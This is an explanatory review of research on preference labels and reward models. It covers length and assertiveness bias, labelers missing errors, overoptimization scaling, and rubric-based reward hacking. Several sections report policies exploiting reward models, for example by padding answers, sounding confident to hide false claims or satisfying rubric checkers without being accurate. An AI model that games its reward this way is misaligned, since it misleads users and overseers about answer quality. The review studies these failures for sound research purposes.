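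To find out how much of the improvement in scores came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. Gains at equal length made up only 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on a dataset of synthetic preferences and 53% on technical answers ranked by upvotes. The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because training made answers so much longer that few ranges contained answers from both before and after. The WebGPT share was 15% when a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the average answer to 120 tokens.

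Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared each method's answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, they preferred the length-trained answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, and the normally trained ones 58% of the time. The two methods were within one percentage point of each other on the other datasets. With 500 test prompts, differences this small could easily be chance, so by this measure the learned reward models were almost no better than the length formula.

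However, the simulated judges' choices depended on more than length. The length-trained model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition and other empty ways of adding length, so the model learned to write more descriptively.

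They also tried removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well for the technical answers, where the policy's average answer fell to 148 tokens, from 257 after normal training, and the simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On the synthetic data, scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing the pairs solved the problem on one of the three datasets, with the label format unchanged.

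People sometimes care about other qualities more than length. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. It scored each quality by taking the share of pairs in which the preferred summary had more of it and subtracting the share in which it had less. The highest scores were for matching the original post's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594).

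Oh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. The summaries it wrote for higher scores were almost always longer (a value of 0.978 for length). These are 2024 models, but the comparison suggests that a model can tend to write at length well beyond what the people in its training data rewarded.

### When length and structure are real merits

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. If the claim about pasta in answer B were true, B would have been longer because it gave the user more information, and a labeler who picked it would not have made a mistake. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate because longer answers can be more informative. Lists can likewise make instructions easier to follow.

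People also stop rewarding length at some point. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive, so the labelers were not simply rewarding length.

None of the regressions can show how much of the weight on length is justified, because correlated criteria are hard to separate when nobody has measured one of them. An experiment could test this by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

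A reward model can learn the wrong rule from reasonable preferences. Movva and colleagues read examples behind the 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators were right to mark those answers down, and they probably don't dislike the subject, but a reward model might learn to penalize it even when a user asks about it.

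### Which errors lower an overall score

Accuracy is harder to study than length because someone has to check the answers. For their first study, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts. Four language models wrote most of them in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself, stating something false or misrepresenting the request.

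The researchers then used lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest estimated effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Four of the ten types, including harmful content and poor grammar, had an estimated effect of zero. They occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, and lasso tends to reduce weak or rare effects to zero, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful content.

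The small weight on factual errors also does not show that people care little about facts, because they may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. The weight depends on which errors the second group of annotators noticed, and the second study suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. If the annotators left many false answers unmarked, those answers would lower the average score of the supposedly error-free answers and make factual errors appear to affect scores less than they do. The raters who gave the overall scores may have missed the same errors.

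Hosking and colleagues also tested whether crowdworkers could judge one type of error without being influenced by the others. They showed some answers with the wrong prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but left their statements just as true. The researchers told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and gave a correct but irrelevant answer as an example.

The crowdworkers correctly rated more than 97% of the mismatched answers below the answer shown beside them. But they also marked the mismatched answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt. They did not mark the answers down for repetition or formatting. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge each error. A per-criterion label can therefore still partly reflect the overall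 verdict, especially when the criterion is hard to check.

### Assertive answers

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers directly by giving models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and to use simple or complex language. Including a baseline with no such instruction, this produced 1,500 answers in five styles. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

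The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error. The last column is the crowdworkers' rate divided by the researchers' rate.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
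| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers wrongly rated cautious answers as less accurate than assertive ones. They marked factual errors three times as often in cautious answers, whereas the researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that an assertive tone was a sign of accuracy. Crowdworkers also missed more misrepresentations of the request in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%.

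The researchers' figures are rough. With 300 answers in five styles, each style has about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The first study used the most common verdict from several workers as each error label. If the second did the same, its results would leave out any error that only one careful worker found. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 22 percentage points on assertive answers.

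Assertive answers also got higher overall ratings. Across the answers, quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Assertive answers may have been rated higher partly because they were more useful. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal was the error that lowered scores most in the first study. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious answer gave a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and a brief description of how to make ordinary gin. The assertive answer gave a recipe, which anyone who wanted the drink would have good reason to prefer.

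Hosking and colleagues say the direction of the relationship between assertiveness and perceived quality is unclear, since people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. The instructions to the models provide a better test than the correlation because the researchers controlled them. Asking for more assertiveness raised perceived quality slightly above the baseline, while asking for caution produced the lowest-rated answers, which suggests that people penalized caution more than they rewarded extra confidence.

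The study's evidence about training is weaker. At a given quality rating, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than answers from Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Consistent with this evidence, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty lost more often in Bai and colleagues' data. They note that this fits earlier findings that training on those data makes models overconfident.

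The study is better evidence about holistic labels than about pairwise ones, because its workers gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between answers. They saw two answers at a time, but a direct choice might give tone or accuracy a different weight.

The other limitation, which matters more for proposed remedies, is that the labels in the table were already per-criterion. Labelers were asked specifically about factual errors, and tone still biased their answers. Asking about accuracy separately does not remove the influence of tone if labelers use tone to judge accuracy.

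### Why labelers miss errors

A labeler can judge the tone of an answer while reading it. Checking a fact means picking out the claim, finding a reliable source and comparing the two, and an answer may contain a dozen claims. For the boiling-water question, anyone can see that B has bullet points and sounds confident. Discovering that pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain requires some physics or a search, and nothing in B shows which sentence needs checking.

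Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed least on factual errors, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and most on refusals, at 0.94. They were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of possible errors. Reading two 300-word answers would take most of that time.

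Labelers asked "Which answer is better?" can simply choose the one that looks better, and nothing on the screen tells them to look anything up. Those paid per comparison earn less if they take the time to check. Bai and colleagues' workers, for example, preferred answers with broken links that they could have discovered with a single click.

Asking people about errors first might make them give errors more weight in their overall judgment. In the first study, one group of workers marked errors and then gave an overall score, and their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's were. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming. But the first group's scores were compared with its own error marks, while the other group's scores were compared with marks made by different people. Someone who thinks an answer contains an error will naturally score it lower, so some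 of the difference would appear even without priming.

Missed errors distort the labels even when labelers care a great deal about accuracy. Suppose a labeler compares two answers that are equally good except that one contains a factual error. If the labeler notices the error, it takes 3 points off that answer's score. If not, the labeler picks at random. With a chance $c$ of noticing, the probability of choosing the wrong answer is

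$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c) + c\,\sigma(-3).$$

The last column of the table gives rough values for $c$, if the crowdworkers' marks were all correct. The answer with the error wins 24% of the time when $c$ is 57%, the value for cautious answers, and 46% of the time when $c$ is 9%, the value for assertive ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would estimate that the error lowers the score of a cautious answer by 1.1 points and that of an assertive answer by less than 0.2, although a labeler who noticed the error would take off 3 points in either case. Training a policy on these scores would do little to remove errors from assertive answers, and the policy could raise the score of a false statement just by making it sound more certain.

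It is less clear how often this happens with real preference labels. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Participants usually preferred human-written answers, but they preferred ChatGPT's 39% of the time, and 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues blamed the answers' wordy, chatty style for misleading people. However, these percentages don't show how many of the preferred ChatGPT answers contained errors.

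Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid annotators, or combining several people's judgments more carefully. Their checks show that people who read more carefully find far more errors, at least in 2023 models' answers about products, news and household tasks. Checking specialist work can take much longer, as the hour-long comparisons in *GDPval* suggest.

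## Reward-model errors that the labels do not explain

A reward model may favor long answers because its labelers did, but training can also produce a preference that the labelers never had. Let $w^*$ be the weight that developers want length to have, $w$ the weight that labelers give it, and $\hat{w}$ the weight that the reward model learns. The total error is then

$$\hat{w}-w^* = \underbrace{(w-w^*)}_{\text{bias in the labels}} + \underbrace{(\hat{w}-w)}_{\text{bias added in fitting}}.$$

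If developers want length to have no weight, but labelers give it a weight of 0.31 and the reward model learns 0.5, the labels account for 0.31 of the error and fitting accounts for the other 0.19. Fitting here includes every source of error between the labels and the finished reward model, such as too little data or features that vary together in the pairs. Finding labelers who don't care about length would remove only the 0.31.

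### Testing reward models on rewritten answers

To measure the bias added in fitting, researchers need to compare people's choices with the reward model's on pairs that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites and excluded the original, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both answers.

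The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged most pairs, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The rate was about 15% for structure but above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

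Part of the 39.4% is noise in the human verdicts. The study's agreement measure counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a split verdict as two thirds, so three raters choosing at random between two responses would score 75% on average. The crowdworkers scored 72% on length and 74% on flattery. They could also call a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance, but their majority verdicts on these features were still unreliable. Agreement on vagueness was 86%, though the raters were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The reward models still went against the majority on vagueness more than half the time.

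To see whether the training labels could explain the conflicts, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four models. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

These imbalances do not show that fitting the reward models to the labels added bias. The models chose the structured version of a rewritten answer 89.5% of the time, but crowdworkers chose it about as often. The models chose the more technical version 47.5% of the time and crowdworkers only 20.9%, but the training labels slightly favored jargon, so the models may have learned this from the labels.

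The evidence is stronger for length and vagueness. The training labels did not favor either feature, and they correlated with both about as much as people's choices on the rewritten pairs did. Yet the reward models chose the longer rewrite 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and chose the vaguer rewrite about 61% of the time. Correlations with other features could cause this through mean bias or correlation leakage, even if the labelers made no mistakes.

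The reward models were trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, which combines several datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human preferences but do not report how many came from people. If language models supplied many of them, the figures of 65.5% and 54.4% partly reflect those models' preferences.

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary pairs, reduced the average conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Only the reductions for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points) were statistically significant.

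Conflicts over structure and flattery each rose by about four points, though chance could explain this. In the added pairs, the answer with the feature always loses, so training on them teaches a reward model to penalize the feature, even when people like it, as they do with structure. Labeling those pairs as ties would have taught the model to score answers the same with or without the feature.

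### Comparisons with no labeling errors

Another way to isolate errors in fitting is to have a computer label the comparisons using a known reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In each pair of recorded attempts at a task, the computer always labeled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train a policy, and measured how often the policy succeeded.

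Each cell in the middle three columns gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, followed by the policy's success rate. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 94% / 4% | 96% / 5% | 97% / 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 89% / 6% | 96% / 44% | 98% / 60% | 99% |
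| Scratch an itch | 87% / 0% | 92% / 0.3% | 93% / 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm was therefore not the main problem, because it had found a policy that the reward model scored highly.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was better, when it should have learned that getting the spoon closer to the mouth was better. Both rules reward the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned rule rewards moving it behind the patient's head.

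More comparisons of the same kind could do little about this. The 780 comparisons were all the possible pairs among 40 attempts, and the 52,326 were all the pairs among 324, so 67 times as many labels covered only about eight times as many attempts.

Accuracy on new comparisons was also a poor predictor of the policy's success. Tien and colleagues simulated a labeler who sometimes chose the worse attempt, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong in the reaching task. Test accuracy stayed at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward model reduced the policy's success rate from 97% to 4%, even though a policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. A reward model that cannot check facts similarly lacks information it needs to score responses correctly.

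For a simulated running robot whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, however, a reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons correctly gave the highest score to the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on that reward model still ran poorly, which the researchers attribute to the reinforcement learning.

These experiments remove labeler error but keep the comparison format, so they don't show whether exact scores would have prevented the failures. Exact scores might not have helped much in the feeding task, because as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, the wrong rule fits them about as well as it fits comparisons.

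### Overoptimization

The best-known experiment of this kind on language models is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized answers against them.

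Two ways to optimize are reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the answer the reward model scores highest is kept. In both cases, the smaller reward model's score rose as optimization continued, while the true score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The true score, relative to the starting policy, closely followed

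$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Near the start, $\alpha$ largely determines how fast the true score rises. The $\beta$ term grows with distance and eventually pulls the score back down.

For best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, where the true score is 1.25 above its starting value. Since the divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, this peak corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers, and picking from more would lower the true score. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$,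 and its predictions were correct up to $n=60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among answers that the reward model places $s$ points above average, the true score is above average by

$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

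If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain is smaller than it looks, but it never turns into a loss. The true score can fall only if the reward model makes more systematic errors on answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers won, which continues to reward length beyond the point where it helps.

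Larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, and more data also reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help, but collecting four times as many did. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the true score reached at a given distance from that point.

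All of this happened even though every label agreed with the reward being measured. But as in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, the labels recorded only which score was higher, so the missing information about how much higher could have contributed. The experiment also leaves out human bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would also cause overoptimization.

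An earlier study did not find a simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the peak gain in true reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. Growth with $\log M$ fit nearly as well (99.0%), but growth in proportion to $M$ fit much worse (57.1%). Over this 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. The pattern persisted when simulated noise changed a third of the labels.

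Their theory suggests that the comparison format is not the main reason for the slow growth. It treats the true scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and shows that the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit comes from the fact that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and it allows for a policy that always finds the best relevant answer among them. Exact scores for those answers would therefore have the same limit. With enough data, comparisons can get within a factor of about 1.4 of it. The independence assumption is unrealistic, however, because it means that a label on one answer reveals nothing about similar answers, and real reward models depend on such generalization.

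Collecting new comparisons during training can help when the policy has moved away from the original data. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. But Tien and colleagues added new comparisons over 50 rounds of training and still got inaccurate rewards and poor policies.

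### Fitting a reward model to known scores

Christiano and colleagues tested the format more directly by training the reward model on the exact total reward of each video clip instead of on comparisons. On the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores. They thought this was probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

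The results for text suggest the opposite. In Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, training on exact score differences gave a much higher true reward than training on only their signs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared training on human ratings with Bradley–Terry training on human preferences for the same answers. Training on ratings did much better across many models, although earlier work had found little difference for models of about 70 billion parameters. The comparison used human ratings rather than known scores, as in the simulation, and its preference data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

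None of these experiments repeats Gao and colleagues' measurements with exact scores instead of comparisons, so they do not show whether scores would delay or prevent the fall in true quality.

The fitting method can also matter when the labels stay the same. Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison. They used each kind of reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored the picks with a separate reward model treated as ground truth. The classifiers' picks generally scored higher than the Bradley–Terry models' picks.

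### Overoptimization with rubrics

Policies can also exploit rewards that use neither pairwise nor holistic labels. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions. The reward came from a language model that checked each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models checked the same answers against the same criteria, but only for evaluation.

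With GPT-4o-mini as the checker during training, the reward rose sharply, while scores from the stronger models rose much less and then leveled off. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous evaluation. By the end, they rejected 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

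With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected criteria on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

Even when the model was trained with the more accurate checker, judges preferred it to the original only if they used the rubric. Judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content and did little to penalize false or irrelevant additions.

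*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. If a rubric for the boiling-water question gave three points for accuracy and one for each of five minor details, answer B could get five points out of eight despite its false claim. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues when it tested rubric-trained policies on kinds of tasks they had not trained on.

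These results show that overoptimization can occur without comparisons or overall verdicts. None of the experiments trained the same policy on both formats, so we can't tell from them whether it is worse with one than with the other.

### Repairs that keep the original labels

If some of the error arises after labeling, developers can reduce it without asking labelers to work differently, for example by choosing better comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents simple grid games with misleading clues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still when the agent stops. Since successful agents stop at the goal, a reward model can mistake still water for success.

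Their method picks the attempt that should be most informative and collects comparisons until that attempt has a place in a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Its place implies how it compares with every other attempt in the ranking. With the same number of comparisons, their method earned an average true reward of 17.7 on a task with lava, and the standard method earned 8.7. The statistical evidence is weak because each result comes from five runs. A wrong label could also spread errors through the ranking.

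Another option is to add artificial pairs to the existing data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as preferred in the new pair. For the boiling-water question, Crome might pair answer A with a copy that gets the effect of air pressure wrong.

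Crome also creates ties by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question. As replies to a question about tax, both answers about boiling water are useless, however long or well formatted they are. These pairs use Liu and colleagues' loss for a tie ($Z=0.5$), which is lowest when both answers get the same score. Unlike the ties in the hotel experiment, these can be made without knowing in advance which features are irrelevant. Before training, the researchers discard artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly.

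Crome keeps the original preference labels unchanged in the training data. In these experiments the labels came from UltraFeedback and were made by GPT-4, so this is not a direct test on human labels. With a 9-billion-parameter model and Bradley–Terry training, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, and on its safety questions from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier method of adding artificial pairs reached 83.5% overall and did slightly better than Crome on difficult chat questions. Crome was also more robust to rewording of the test answers and to added irrelevant text. Leaving out the ties made it less robust.

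The gains do not prove that fitting caused the original errors, because Crome adds information that the labels lacked. Each rewritten pair is in effect a language model's label on a single criterion, and the model's judgment determines what counts as quality. If the original labels came from people who rewarded length for its own sake, those labels would still be in the data, and the artificial pairs could only outweigh them.

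## Experiments that change the label format

The most direct way to measure how much the label format matters is to change it and compare the resulting models. In a clean test, the same people would judge the same answers for the same amount of paid time. The researchers would train on each kind of label in the same way and compare the models on a measure that favors neither format. They would also change one property of the label at a time, asking either for grades instead of comparisons or for judgments on separate criteria instead of an overall verdict.

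The experiments that come closest to meeting these conditions each miss at least one. The training condition cannot be met exactly, because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot take a label that marks a sentence as false as input.

On paper, more detailed labels can only help. Suppose a rubric has criteria with weights $w_j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's score is

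$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and the answer with the higher score wins. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, per-criterion labels on both answers therefore determine a pairwise label, but a pairwise label doesn't reveal which criteria each answer met. The catch is that this preference follows the rubric. A labeler who compares the two answers directly may respond to something the rubric leaves out, or weigh its criteria differently, so a comparison can also hold information that the rubric labels lack.

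### Rewarding sentences instead of whole answers

The best-known comparison of formats is by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. One of its two experiments involved no new human labels. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector whose scores run from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy received a single reward of $1-P(y)$ at the end of its text $y$, where $P$ is the Perspective score. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence $y_j$, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence:

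$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total differs from the single reward only by a constant. Both versions therefore rank finished texts the same way, and only the timing of the reward changes.

Training GPT-2 with one reward per sentence reduced toxicity much more than training it with one reward per text. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with one reward per text, and 0.081 with one per sentence. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, and the text stayed about as fluent as the original model's. To bring fluency to similar levels, the researchers weighted the penalty on drifting from the starting model at 0.3 for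 whole texts and 0.1 for sentences. The weaker penalty may account for some of the gap.

This is good evidence that credit assignment is an obstacle, but it reveals little about labels, because the same detector supplied both sets of rewards and the sentence-level rewards contained no extra human judgment. Developers could get a similar benefit without asking labelers for anything new if their reward model gave sensible scores to unfinished answers.

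### Marking errors by type and place

For their other experiment, Wu and colleagues collected both kinds of label from people. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. The policy was T5-large, a small language model first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualification task then marked three types of error in the model's answers to about 2,850 further training questions, one answer per question. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error.

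| Type of error | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Reward model's accuracy | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) | 0.3 |

Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers converted the marks into a judgment on each unit of text. Agreement on these judgments was much better, though some of it was due to chance. Workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people randomly guessing "incomplete" at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

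The same group of workers also gave preference labels by comparing all six pairs of four answers to each question, considering every error they could find. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65. The test therefore matched labelers and time unusually well, but the comparisons covered four answers per question while the marks covered one. Dropping ties left 14,981 pairs for the preference reward model.

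During training, the policy's reward for the token at position $t$ was

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that the reward model for error type $k$ gives to unit $j$ of the answer, $w_k$ is the weight of that error type, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the unit's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. For the first two error types, $R_k$ is +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one.

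Suppose this system scored answer B about boiling water, treating each sentence as one unit. The correct sentence about air pressure would earn $0.3+0.5=0.8$. The sentence claiming that food cooks faster is relevant but false, so it would earn $0.3-0.5=-0.2$.

The completeness reward was closer to the usual format than the other two. Workers marked the errors in each answer and rewrote it to fix them. The researchers matched new sampled answers to the passages that the corrected version drew on, paired the answers by how much of this material they covered, and trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs compared answers only on completeness, not on overall quality. This reward also used human-written corrections, and the preference labels included nothing equivalent.

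The table gives the automatic results on the test questions. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of units in which the reward models detected no error. Rouge measures word overlap with human-written answers.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
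| Trained on error marks | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Factuality improved about twice as much with error marks as with preferences. But the factuality score comes from the reward model trained on error marks, and the error-mark policy was trained to maximize that score. The relevance and completeness scores have the same problem. Neither policy was trained on Rouge, and their Rouge scores barely differ.

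Human judgments of 200 test answers are more convincing. Workers found fewer false and fewer irrelevant passages in the answers of the policy trained on error marks, while training on preferences had increased irrelevance and repetition. The policy trained on error marks gave the more complete answer to 39 questions and the less complete one to 19, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the workers used the same error categories as the training labels, so this test also favors that format.

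When workers chose the better answer overall, they preferred the policy trained on error marks in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large (61 wins to 49) about three times in ten. Even a draw on this measure is a respectable result for error marks, because the other policy was trained directly on overall preferences.

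Wu and colleagues also report that their reward models were 70.9% accurate for completeness and 57.2% accurate for overall preference, which they take as support for the idea that overall judgments are more ambiguous. However, the completeness model had to reproduce an ordering that came from a text-matching formula and was free of careless mistakes, while the preference model had to predict human judgments of everything at once. The 57.2% accuracy does show that the preference policy was trained against a very weak reward model, so a better one might have narrowed the gap between the policies.

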